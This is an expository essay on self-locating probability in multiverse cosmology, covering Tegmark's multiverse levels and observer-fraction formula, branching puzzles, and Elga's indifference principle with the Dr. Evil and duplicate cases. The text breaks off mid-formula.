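# Self-locating probability in multiverses: predicting from the fraction of observers who share your past

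## Worlds large enough to contain copies of you

Self-locating probability concerns how confident an observer should be about who, where or when they are, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. The subject rarely comes up in everyday life, because people usually know these things or can find them out, but it does come up in cosmology. Several theories in modern physics imply a multiverse, a reality with many regions, branches or worlds that cannot be observed from one another. Some of these multiverses are so large that they contain other people with exactly your memories. Max Tegmark (2003) argued in *Parallel Universes* that in such a reality, even knowing everything that exists would not let you compute what you will see next, because you could not tell which of these people you are. The best you could do is work out what fraction of them will see each outcome. Philosophers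 have studied the same kind of ignorance since at least the 1960s, using much smaller examples.

### Why there should be copies

*Parallel Universes*, a popular version of Tegmark's article in *Scientific American*, illustrates duplication with a two-dimensional universe that has room for four particles. Each of the four slots is either full or empty, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible arrangements. If more than 16 such universes lie side by side, at least two must match. Sixteen universes form a square four universes wide, so the nearest duplicate is typically about four universe-widths away.

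The same reasoning applies to the observable part of the real universe if it too has a finite number of possible arrangements. In classical physics the number is infinite. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) gives the example of a chair, which you can move by a centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter, and so on without end. Quantum mechanics makes the number finite, because quantum uncertainty makes states that are too close together impossible to distinguish, even in principle.

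In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin count the possible histories of an observable region from when the early universe became transparent until now. They divide the region's history into small cells of space and time, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history is then a list of which bin each cell falls into. With C cells and B bins there are B^C histories, which is finite as long as B and C are. This number has roughly 10^244 digits even with the smallest cells that physicists consider meaningful, and fewer than 10^150 digits with cells the size of an atom. The argument is weakest on gravity, which allows matter to reach unlimited densities, for instance inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin put all extreme densities into one bin, arguing that no observer could tell such histories apart. They describe the whole argument as "far from being a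 rigorous proof". They also give an easier argument that is enough for questions about self-location. If minds work like discrete computers, a finite region can contain only finitely many sequences of thoughts and perceptions in a finite time.

A finite list of possibilities produces copies only if there are enough regions and they vary in a suitably random way. An infinite space could otherwise contain the same galaxy repeated forever. Cosmologists expect this randomness because quantum fluctuations set the initial pattern of matter during inflation, a very brief and rapid stretching of space in the early universe. Tegmark calls the result "ergodic", meaning that rerunning the universe many times and looking at the same place would give the same spread of outcomes as looking at many places in a single universe. Any history with a probability above zero, however tiny, then has infinitely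 many chances to occur. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin point out in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that a given history could still occur only a few times, just as an endless series of coin tosses could all land heads, but the probability of this is zero.

Tegmark estimated in 2003 that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away. A sphere with a radius of 100 light-years, identical to the one around us, should be about 10^(10^91) metres away. The people at its centre will have the same experiences as we do for the next century, because nothing from outside the sphere can reach them sooner. A region the size of our observable universe should repeat after about 10^(10^115) metres. For comparison, the most distant objects anyone can see are about 4 × 10^26 metres away.

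The last of these estimates is the four-slot calculation on a larger scale. Tegmark calculates that about 10^115 protons would fit into the observable universe if it were no hotter than 10^8 kelvin, given the quantum rule that no two protons can occupy the same state. The region actually contains only about 10^80. Each slot is full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) arrangements, and the distance to the nearest match is roughly the cube root of that number, measured in units of the region's radius. At this scale, neither the cube root nor the choice of units matters much. Switching from metres to light-years removes only 16 digits out of something like 10^115.

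These numbers are very rough. The *Scientific American* version has 28, 92 and 118 as the top exponents, and raising the last one from 115 to 118 multiplies the number of digits by a thousand. Tegmark also thinks the estimates are far too cautious, because they only count states and ignore the processes that form planets and drive evolution everywhere, so your nearest copy is probably much closer. The philosophical argument requires only that the copies exist, however far away they are.

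### Is space that big?

The evidence that space is infinite is weaker than Tegmark suggested when he called the existence of such distant regions "rather uncontroversial". His claim that matter is spread evenly on large scales is well supported. In galaxy surveys, the amount of matter in a sphere about 10^25 metres in radius varies by as little as 1% from place to place, and it varies even less on larger scales, so it would be odd if matter stopped just beyond the edge of what we can see.

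Whether space is infinite depends partly on its curvature. A space with positive curvature closes on itself, like the surface of a globe, and is finite. A flat space, or an "open" one that curves the other way, can go on forever. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines data from a large survey of galaxies and intergalactic gas with the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the big bang) and finds a curvature parameter of 0.0021 ± 0.0011, where zero means flat and positive values mean open. That is within about two standard errors of flat, on the open side. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that the main spectra from the earlier Planck satellite data, taken alone, favoured a closed space at more than three standard errors, while most other measurements agree with flatness.

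Even an exactly flat space could be finite if its opposite sides join up, as on a video game screen where a character leaves on the right and reappears on the left. Astronomers have looked for the patterns this would leave in the microwave background. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi et al., 2026) reports that searches have found no definitive evidence of such a space, but have excluded only some of the possible shapes. No measurement with an error bar can show that space is infinite, since a very slight positive curvature would always fit as well.

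The positive case for infinite space comes mostly from theory. In most models of inflation, the stretching of space ends in separate patches, never everywhere at once. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that each patch is infinite when time is measured by clocks inside it, even if its volume is finite when time is measured from outside. Anyone who accepts inflation in this form therefore has a reason to accept infinite space. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) sets out the other assumptions that the argument for copies needs, including that a particular account of quantum histories is correct. The argument doesn't require infinite space, though, because a finite space would also contain copies if it were wide enough compared with 10^(10^29) metres.

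### Four levels of multiverse

Tegmark sorts multiverses into four levels, ordered from the least speculative to the most.

Level I consists of the distant regions just described, where the laws of physics are the same and only the starting arrangement of matter differs. We cannot observe these regions now, and we never will if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, answers the objection that this puts them outside science by comparing them to the interiors of black holes. Nobody can look inside a black hole and report back, but physicists take seriously what general relativity implies about the inside because the theory has done well wherever they could test it.

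At Level II, each patch where inflation has ended is a "bubble" containing a whole Level I multiverse. Besides differing in their contents, the bubbles may have different physical constants, different particles, or even a different number of large dimensions. String theory, an unconfirmed candidate for a unified theory of gravity and quantum mechanics, may allow something like 10^500 variants. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) is sympathetic to the idea, but stresses that it is an experimentally unverified hypothesis and does not follow rigorously from string theory.

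Level III comes from quantum mechanics. The theory's basic equation is deterministic, and applying it to a measurement with two possible outcomes gives a state that contains both. In the "many-worlds" interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both outcomes happen, each in its own branch. An observer who makes the measurement becomes two observers who share every memory up to that moment, and the copies don't depend on enormous distances. Tegmark holds that Level III adds no new kinds of world to the first two levels, just more copies. Whether the branches exist is sharply disputed. Janssen describes many-worlds as one of several interpretations that give identical predictions, so no measurement can decide between them. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that the alternatives do not at present reproduce everything that quantum theory successfully predicts,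 so anyone who accepts the theory is more or less committed to the branches, though he admits that this is controversial.

Level IV, Tegmark's own proposal and by far the most speculative, is the claim that our physical world is a mathematical structure and that all other mathematical structures exist in the same sense, including those with entirely different equations of physics. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) defines a mathematical structure as a set of abstract entities with relations between them. One of its examples has just two elements. We can call them 0 and 1, with the rules 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0, or "even" and "odd", with the familiar rules for adding even and odd numbers. Both descriptions are of the same structure because only the names differ, not the pattern of relations.

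For the first half of this claim, Tegmark argues that if there is a world independent of human beings, a complete description of it must be free of human concepts, and removing those concepts leaves only entities and relations. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) objects that this shows at most that the world has a mathematical structure, not that it is one. Tegmark replies that if two structures match element for element, there is no meaningful difference between them. This seems to assume what he needs to prove, that the world is nothing more than a structure. For the second half, he points out that if only some structures were physically real, we would have to explain why those and not others. That is a reason to find Level IV attractive, but it isn't evidence for it. The problem of not knowing which copy you are doesn't depend on Level IV, because it already arises at Levels I and III.

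### The bird and the frog

Because observers in other worlds might be nothing like us, Tegmark uses the general term "self-aware substructure" (SAS) for any part of a mathematical structure that perceives itself as existing in a physically real world. Human beings are examples.

He then distinguishes two ways of viewing a structure that contains such observers. The bird perspective is that of a mathematician studying the whole structure from outside, and the frog perspective is that of an observer living inside it. In a world of particles that obey Newton's law of gravity, the bird sees all of history laid out in four dimensions, where nothing moves and each particle is a long strand. A particle with constant velocity is a straight strand, and the strands of two particles orbiting each other form a double helix. The frog is itself a thick bundle of strands, twisted together in a way that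 stores and processes information, but it sees objects move and time pass. The two views differ more in the quantum case, where the bird sees a single state evolve without randomness and the frog sees measurements give apparently random results.

Suppose you had the complete bird's view. You would know every strand in the structure and could find every bundle with your memories, but nothing in the view would mark one of these bundles as you.

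### A map without an arrow

The same gap appears outside cosmology. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around the main library at Stanford. He reads a detailed account of the library and a biography of Rudolf Lingens. However much he reads, he does not know that he is in aisle five on floor six, or that the biography is about him.

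Beliefs of this kind, about one's own position in the world, are called self-locating beliefs. We normally express them with words like "I", "here" and "now". Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argues that ordinary descriptions cannot replace these words. Two lost campers may agree that every sentence in their guidebook is true and still disagree about which lake they are looking at. Such beliefs also affect what people do. Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, and stopping only when he realised "I am making a mess".

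David Lewis's example of two gods is designed to show that someone can know every fact about their world and still not know who they are in it. Lingens might be able to identify himself by reading more, since a complete account would mention a confused man in aisle five wearing a particular jacket, and he could look down at his own. Lewis's gods already know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. It may be hard to imagine a god who cannot tell what he is throwing, but Lewis suggests that they see every part of their world equally well and so have no viewpoint to go by. Exact copies are a clearer case, because any description you might use to pick yourself out, down to the last memory, fits all of them. Some philosophers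 deny that self-locating beliefs form a special category, but the argument about multiverses requires only that this kind of ignorance be possible.

Tegmark says that this ignorance "kills the traditional notion of determinism". That is too strong if determinism is a claim about the world, because the future of every copy may be completely fixed. But you can't forecast your own future from the state of the world alone. You would also need what Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, calls your location (i, j, t), which specifies the structure you are in, which SAS you are in that structure, and which moment of that SAS's experience this is.

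Someone who does not know their location can still think some locations more likely than others. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Tegmark treats probability this way, as a subjective quantity, like odds, that is useful for making predictions. A conditional probability, written P(A|B) and read "the probability of A given B", is the credence we should have in A if we take B for granted. To calculate it, we discard the cases in which B is false and find A's share of the remaining probability. In symbols, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Conditioning on B means adopting P(A|B) as one's credence in A after learning B.

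Suppose that the library has six floors with ten aisles each, and that Lingens starts with equal credence in being in each of the 60 aisles. (Whether he should start this way is a serious question, but we will grant it for now.) His credence that he is on floor six is 10/60, or one in six. Then he notices that the carpet is red. According to the map, 12 aisles have red carpet, and three of these are on floor six. His credence that he is on floor six should rise to 3/12, or one in four. The carpets were already on the map, so he has learned nothing new about the library, only something about where he is in it.

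Lingens can continue this way, aisle by aisle, until only one possibility is left, but in a multiverse with copies of you, this procedure cannot narrow the possibilities to one. Conditioning on everything you remember and perceive removes every observer whose experience differs from yours in any way, but it leaves all of your copies, whose futures may differ. Tegmark's formula and his three predictions concern what to expect when only your copies remain. In an infinite space there are infinitely many copies, so it is not obvious what a "fraction" of them means.

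## From shared memories to fractions of observers

In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark starts from how people test a theory. We calculate how likely it makes various future perceptions, given our past ones, and then compare these predictions with what we perceive. In a multiverse, more than one observer usually has your past, and you can't tell which one you are. Tegmark concludes that the probability you give each outcome must be the fraction of these observers who will perceive it.

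The first premise describes ordinary scientific practice. To predict how long a pendulum takes to swing, a physicist needs its length and the local strength of gravity. Neither measurement is exact, so the physicist uses a range of values for each and gets a range of swing times. In his 1997 paper on Level IV, Tegmark redescribes this uncertainty as uncertainty about one's location. Gravity varies from place to place, so someone who doesn't know its exact strength doesn't know exactly where in the world they are. Someone who has made a quantum measurement without seeing the result doesn't know which branch they are in. Level IV adds uncertainty about which structure one belongs to, and so about which equation to use for the pendulum. A physicist who believes in a single small universe can ignore this redescription and draw the same error bars, but it allows believers in a multiverse to go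 on making predictions in much the usual way.

Some ordinary cosmology already relies on fractions of this kind. Tegmark gives the example of a once popular model in which space is open. The hot and cold spots in the microwave background look too large for this model, but their average size varies randomly from region to region, so a few regions would have large spots even if the model were true. According to Tegmark, when cosmologists say they have ruled out the model with 99.9% confidence, they mean that if it were true, fewer than one region in a thousand would have spots as large as ours.

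The second premise, that other observers share your past, is true only if reality is large enough. The third, that nothing you know picks you out, is true almost by definition, because an observer who differed from you in a way you could detect would not have exactly your memories and perceptions. Most of the difficulty is in the conclusion, which assumes the indifference principle, examined in the next section, that you should give equal credence to locations you cannot tell apart from the inside. The conclusion also assumes there is only one fraction to calculate.

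### Deriving the formula

Let Y stand for everything an observer has perceived up to now, and X for something it might perceive a time Δt later. We want P(X|Y), the probability of perceiving X given Y. As before, a location L = (i, j, t) specifies a structure i, an observer j in that structure, and a moment t of that observer's experience. In philosophy, *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (Meacham 2010) uses nearly the same labels, representing self-locating beliefs with triples of a world, a time and an individual.

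If the world is purely mathematical, a location L determines what the observer there perceives, so P(X|L) is 1 if that observer perceives X and 0 otherwise. Nobody can yet calculate which it is for a realistic structure, but the derivation only assumes that an answer exists.

It also needs a standard rule for splitting a probability into cases. If exactly one of the cases B₁, B₂, and so on is true, then

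P(A) = P(A|B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A|B₂) × P(B₂) + ...

Lingens, lost in the library, could use this rule to find his credence that the nearest book is in French. For each floor, he would multiply the share of French books there by his credence that he is on that floor, and then add up the results. Tegmark applies the rule twice, once to the observer's present location L₀ and once to its later location L₁:

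P(X|Y) = Σ P(X|L₁) × P(L₁|L₀) × P(L₀|Y)

The Σ means that we add up this product over every pair of locations. From right to left, the factors are the probability that you are now at L₀ given what you have perceived, the probability that you will be at L₁ given that you are now at L₀, and the probability that you will perceive X at L₁.

The rightmost factor comes from Bayes' theorem, which turns a conditional probability around:

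P(L₀|Y) = P(Y|L₀) × P(L₀) / P(Y)

P(L₀) is the prior, your credence in being at L₀ before you take your perceptions into account. Tegmark uses a uniform prior, which is the same for every location. P(Y) doesn't depend on L₀ either, so P(L₀|Y) is proportional to P(Y|L₀). Locations where the observer has perceived something other than Y get zero credence, and the rest get equal credence. If a million locations fit your past, your credence in each is one in a million.

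The middle factor connects the present location to the later one. It is zero unless L₁ is in the same structure as L₀ and exactly Δt later. When both conditions hold, it equals P(j₁|i, j₀), the probability that observer j₀ in structure i will be observer j₁ after the interval. Without branching, this probability is 1 if j₁ and j₀ are the same observer and 0 otherwise. The factor is included because in many-worlds quantum mechanics one observer can become several, so even someone who knew L₀ exactly would not know L₁. Meacham uses a similar link, the epistemic successor relation, which connects a believer at one time to a believer in the same world at the next time, who may or may not be the same person.

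Putting the three factors together gives Tegmark's general formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(X|Y) ∝ Σ P(X|i, j₁, t+Δt) × P(j₁|i, j₀) × P(Y|i, j₀, t)

If no observer branches, it simplifies to

P(X|Y) ∝ Σ P(X|i, j, t+Δt) × P(Y|i, j, t)

Both factors in the simpler formula are 0 or 1, so the sum counts the locations where the observer perceives Y and then X. To turn this count into a probability, we divide it by the total for all possible values of X. If ten observers share Y and three of them go on to perceive X, then P(X|Y) is 3/10.

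The formula doesn't depend on Level IV. Someone who thinks only one structure exists can leave out the sum over i and count the observers in that structure. The sums become a problem if there are infinitely many locations, because a uniform prior then has no obvious meaning. Tegmark treats the labels as purely formal at this stage, and a later section discusses this problem.

### The dead and the crowded

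The final division excludes observers who will perceive nothing. Suppose four observers share Y. One will see red, one will see blue, and two will die before they see anything. The formula gives red a probability of 1/2 because the counts for red and blue are equal, although only one of the four will see red. Tegmark's formula is therefore best understood as a forecast of what you will perceive if you perceive anything. *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (2026) makes the corresponding point about quantum branches. If only some outcomes leave a later observer, dividing by the total weight of those outcomes gives the probability of a result given that someone is left to record it. This is a valid quantity, but it isn't the unconditional probability of the result.

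The uniform prior also gives more weight to structures with more observers, because it treats all locations alike. Suppose that structure 1 contains two observers with your past, one of whom will perceive X, and structure 2 contains eight, two of whom will perceive X. The formula gives 3/10, because three of the ten observers will perceive X. If you instead divided your credence equally between the structures, and then equally among the observers in each, the answer would be (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 2/8) = 3/8. The formula gives equal weight to locations, but at the end of the 1997 paper, Tegmark describes it as giving equal weight to all the structures that are consistent with X and Y. That description sounds more like the method that gives 3/8.

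Counting everyone together seems natural if both structures exist. It is more contentious if only one exists and you don't know which, because a theory then gains credence just by containing more observers. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2024) analyses a puzzle in which a fair coin decides whether someone wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), forgetting the first waking before the second. On waking, they might give heads a credence of 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings goes with heads, or 1/2, because the coin is fair. Barlow shows that several plausible principles cannot all hold in this case, and that the answer depends on which one we give up.

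### A class that splits

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, get to fractions by a shorter route. They start with all the observers who have identical information, including irrelevant details such as their address and the name of their dog. This is their ideal reference class, the set of observers among whom you reason as if you were a random member. (For practical purposes they allow wider classes, which a later section discusses.) When the members of the class make a measurement, they learn different things, so the class splits into subclasses, one for each possible dataset D_j. The probability of a dataset is the fraction f_j of observers who end up in its subclass:

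P(D_j) = f_j

This gives every member of the original class the same weight. Garriga and Vilenkin justify the equal weights by pointing out that the members have identical information, so none of them can tell which member they are.

Each further measurement splits the subclasses again. Suppose eight of twelve observers get result D in a first measurement, and two of these eight get result E in a second. At the start, the probability of getting both is 2/12. Someone who has got D can update her probability for E to (2/12) / (8/12) = 1/4. She could also ignore the old fractions and count the observers who now share her information. Two of these eight will get E, so the answer is again 1/4. Garriga and Vilenkin compare the resulting tree to the branching of the quantum state in many-worlds. Unlike many-worlds branching, though, their tree can split a class without splitting any person, since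 a copy of you in a distant region of space has only one future. When people split as well, updating and recounting can give different answers.

### Red and blue

Suppose three observers, A, B and C, share the history Y. A will see red and B will see blue. C will split into three observers, one of whom will see red and two of whom will see blue. What fraction of observers will see red?

If today's observers count equally, A, B and C each get a weight of 1/3. All of A's weight and a third of C's go to red, so the probability of red is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. If we instead count the observers who exist after the split equally, two of the five see red, so the probability is 2/5. We could also count today's observers who have at least one future in which they see red. That gives 2/3 (A and C), but the same count for blue also gives 2/3 (B and C). These fractions add up to more than 1, so they can't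 be the probabilities of red and blue.

That last way of counting is close to an objection Barrett has raised to probability in many-worlds. Barrett argues that if you are about to split and you regard both later observers as your future selves, each outcome should have probability 1. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) replies that the probabilities belong to what the later observers record, not to whether they exist. C is certain to have a successor who sees red and others who see blue, but "the record is red" and "the record is blue" are still different events, and we can give them probabilities that add to 1. This answers the objection, but it doesn't determine what probability each event should get.

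Tegmark's general formula gives red a probability of 4/9 if C's three successors have equal branching factors. The branching factor P(j₁|i, j₀) is a conditional probability, so the three factors must add up to 1, but they don't have to be equal. If a proportion p of C's weight goes to red, the probability of red is (1 + p)/3, which could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. Giving each successor a factor of 1 and dividing by the total at the end would give 2/5. Tegmark may encourage this when he explains that the simpler formula gives weight 1 to every case of perceiving Y and then X, and that the general formula works analogously.

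Garriga and Vilenkin also use both descriptions. In the body of their paper, they give equal weight to each member of the original class, which leads to 4/9 (again if C's successors share C's weight equally). Their abstract defines the probabilities as the relative numbers of observers in each subclass, which leads to 2/5. The two descriptions agree for copies in distant regions of space, because no observer splits.

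### Dividing credence or copying it

Philosophers have debated the same choice by asking how beliefs should change when a person splits. Meacham proposed a rule that copies the original person's full credence to each successor and then scales all credences down so that they total 1. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, argues that the successors should divide the credence between them, because "you can't bequeath more than you own". Each successor's share is a "transition probability", which plays the same role as Tegmark's branching factor.

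Schwarz tests the rules on a case much like ours. You might be any of three people on three different planets, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/3. One of the three will split in two, and one successor will find that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. One of the two who don't split will also find that it is Monday, and the other that it is Tuesday. Copying and scaling gives each of the four later people 1/4, so your credence that you were the one who split rises to 1/2, whichever day you find it is. You would know in advance that the evidence would make you more confident of this, whatever it turned out to be.

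The same thing happens with red and blue:

| Rule | Red | Blue | Credence in having been C, after red | Credence in having been C, after blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's observers count equally, and C's successors share C's third | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| All later observers count equally | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Everyone starts with a credence of 1/3 in being C. If all later observers count equally, that credence rises after either colour. If C's successors instead divide C's 1/3 among themselves, it falls to 1/4 after red and rises to 2/5 after blue. The average, weighted by the probability of each colour, is still 4/9 × 1/4 + 5/9 × 2/5 = 1/3.

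This is a good reason to prefer 4/9, but it creates a problem for Tegmark's argument. Suppose C splits a minute before anyone sees a colour. During that minute, five observers have the same memories, and none of them can tell which of the five she is. If we run the argument again, each should expect red with probability 2/5. Tegmark's formula gives the same answer, because five locations now fit the shared history and no more branching will happen. Someone who follows the formula throughout therefore goes from 4/9 to 2/5 without learning anything relevant. Schwarz's rule avoids this because C's successors keep 1/9 each while A and B keep 1/3 each. But then observers who cannot tell themselves apart no longer give equal credence to being each of the five, and the argument was based on equal credence.

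One problem with counting successors is that the answer depends on when we count. *One world versus many* (2009) describes an experiment with three outcomes, where only outcome 1 is followed by a second experiment, which has two outcomes. After the first experiment there are three successors, one of whom has seen outcome 1. After the second there are four, two of whom have seen it, so its share has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. The paper is about how much an agent should care about each successor, but the arithmetic is the same for credences. It argues that an agent who counts successors has an incomplete policy, not an incoherent one. Parents can value all their children equally and all their grandchildren equally, and still need a further rule for dividing an inheritance. One consistent rule is to divide the shares equally at every split, which gives 1/6 to each successor who remembers both experiments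 and 1/3 to each of the others.

Quantum branches can't simply be weighted equally. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* argues that there is no fact about how many successors see a given result, because the division of the quantum state into branches is partly arbitrary and branching is generally continuous. Even if we could count branches, weighting them equally would be "empirically disastrous" (*Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, 2014), because real measurements follow the Born rule. Under this rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, a number that the quantum state assigns to it. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) proposes weights for observers that give the Born rule when each branch has one observer, and equal credence when several observers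 are on the same branch. If C's split is a quantum one, with a Born weight of 1/2 for red and 1/4 for each of the blues, then p is 1/2 and the probability of red is (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. Schwarz agrees that the transition probabilities have to match the Born weights for many-worlds to make the right predictions, but doubts the existing arguments for why they should.

### Three questions for one formula

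Tegmark's three predictions all come from adding up the same kind of terms. Suppose that, of the two structures from earlier, structure 1 has 20 observers and structure 2 has 30. Ten of these 50 observers have the history Y, two in structure 1 and eight in structure 2, and three of the ten will go on to perceive X. For simplicity, assume that no observer splits and that each counts at only one moment.

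Eight of the ten observers with history Y are in structure 2, so if your observations so far match Y, the probability that you are in structure 2 is 8/10. In general, the probability of a structure is proportional to the number of locations in it that fit Y. The first prediction, in the words of the 2003 survey, is that our structure is "the most generic one that is consistent with our observations". Something is generic if most cases, counted by weight, are of that kind. A later section covers what this means for laws of physics.

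Three of the ten observers will perceive X next, so the probability that you will perceive X next is 3/10. This is the original use of the formula, and it leads to the second prediction, that our future observations will be "the most generic ones that are consistent with our past observations".

If you assume only that you exist, you can ask what you should expect to have perceived so far. All 50 observers then count, and ten of them have the history Y, so its probability is 1/5. The probability of Y is proportional to the sum of P(Y|i, j, t) over all locations that contain an observer. The third prediction is that our past observations are "the most generic ones that are consistent with our existence".

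These predictions are statistical, so a single unlikely observation can be strong evidence against a theory without strictly refuting it. Tegmark compares them to a prediction in quantum mechanics. If we prepare a silver atom with its spin pointing in one direction and measure the spin at 3° to that direction, quantum mechanics gives "down" a probability of less than 0.1%. Seeing "down" once would rule out the theory with more than 99.9% confidence.

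The argument from shared memories supports the third prediction less well than the other two. You know what you have perceived, so you cannot be any of the 40 observers with a different history. To treat your history as a random draw from all 50, you have to set your memories aside and assume typicality, that you are like a random member of the wider class. Garriga and Vilenkin do this deliberately when they want to explain a value that physicists have already measured instead of predicting an unknown one. They ignore the measured value and use a wider class of observers, who agree with us about the other constants but may have found a different value for this one.

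The list of three predictions dates from the 2003 survey. The 1997 paper had only two, and the numbering changed:

| What we take for granted | What we ask about | 1997 | 2003 | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our observations | Our structure | Prediction 1 | Prediction 1 | 8/10 for structure 2 |
| Our past observations | Our future observations | Not listed separately | Prediction 2 | 3/10 for X |
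| Our existence | Our past observations | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 | 1/5 for Y |

In the old Prediction 2, Tegmark used "our observations" to mean everything we have observed in our lives so far, so adding the word "past" in 2003 did not change its meaning. He thought the prediction was useful in practice only as an extra way to rule out the theory. He called predictions of this kind "Descartes" predictions because they start only from the fact that we exist and think.

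The prediction about the future was newly listed as a separate item, but the 1997 formula already gave it. The earlier paper included it under Prediction 1, which was meant both to guide the search for the right structure and to predict experimental results. Separating these two roles makes sense because even someone certain of which structure they were in could have many copies there with different futures.

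## Whether a fraction of observers is a probability

Suppose 100 observers have exactly your memories, and 43 of them are about to see red while the other 57 are about to see blue. By the reasoning of the last section, you should be 43% confident that you will see red. But getting from a fraction of the group to your confidence about one member takes a further premise, usually the indifference principle. Under this principle, your credence in being each observer is 1/100, so your credences in being each of the 43 who will see red add up to 43%.

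### Dr. Evil's duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) is the best-known defence of this principle. In Elga's example, Dr. Evil is on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. A group of philosophers, who he knows never lie, send him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his battlestation. The duplicate's experiences always match his, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

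Dr. Evil might object that he remembers growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes, his having no memory of an earlier waking gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock, because he would have none at two either. We should normally trust our memories, but not when we know that the same memories also occur in another situation, where they are misleading.

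In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) disputes this. He points out that on some theories of evidence, your evidence depends partly on your actual surroundings. The real Dr. Evil could then have evidence that his duplicate lacks, even though neither of them can tell. Weatherson doesn't rest his case on these theories, but people who hold them will think the principle is either false or useless.

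Elga's principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centered world is much like Tegmark's location, but it specifies a possible world instead of a mathematical structure. Two centered worlds are similar only if they belong to the same possible world and the observers at their centers have indistinguishable experiences. Elga deliberately excludes comparisons between different possible worlds. In some possible world, a brain in a vat has exactly your experiences, and he thinks it would be absurd to be as confident that you are that brain as that you are the person you take yourself to be.

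Elga's principle supports Tegmark's uniform prior only if all the structures exist as parts of one world. If only one exists and you don't know which, the principle only requires you to divide your credence equally among the observers who share your past within each structure. In the earlier example of two structures with two and eight such observers, your credence in X could be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, depending on how plausible you find each structure. Even if all the structures exist, they may not make up one possible world. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, counts a whole multiverse as one world because its universes can usually be causally connected or have common causes. Tegmark's separate mathematical structures have no such connection.

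The wording of Elga's indifference principle also needs two changes. Weatherson imagines 1,000 duplicates in a circle of coloured cells, with the colour changing so gradually that neighbouring cells look the same. If each pair of neighbouring cells gets equal credence, all 1,000 cells do, so someone who can see that her walls are green must give each red cell as much credence as each green one. Elga could avoid this by counting two locations as similar only if exactly the same locations are indistinguishable from both. The second problem arises when you are unsure of a continuous quantity, such as the half-life of a new element. Every fully specified location then gets zero credence, so any beliefs about who you are would satisfy the principle. To fix this, the principle has to cover groups of locations as well as single ones. Neither problem is serious for exact copies.

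### Al and the coin

Elga argues from a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. Al and the duplicate wake up in states that neither can tell apart, and Elga wants to show that each should be 50% confident of being Al. He adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and make the duplicate whichever way it lands, so the coin should not affect Al's opinion about who he is. When Al wakes up, he has four possibilities to consider, because the coin could have landed heads or tails and he could be Al or the duplicate.

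The argument has three premises:

1. Al's credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he takes it for granted that he is Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he takes it for granted that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

The second premise implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a total probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate".

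| | He is Al | He is the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The third premise is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another case, in which the researchers let only one person wake up. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake up in exactly this state however it landed. His credence in heads should therefore stay at 10%, as the third premise requires.

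The same argument works for any two similar locations, even if Al is unsure about many other things. We apply it to what he should believe on the assumption that he is at one of the two.

Elga admits he is uncomfortable with one consequence. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences and would be tortured if they surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of them and refuse to surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of brains of their own, and Dr. Evil with millions. It seems odd for the fate of the Earth to depend on who can make more brains, but it isn't a contradiction.

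### What Al learns by waking up

The third premise does nearly all the work. Suppose Al's credence that he is Al is some number a, whichever way the coin landed. His credence in heads, given the third premise's "either-or" information, is then

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

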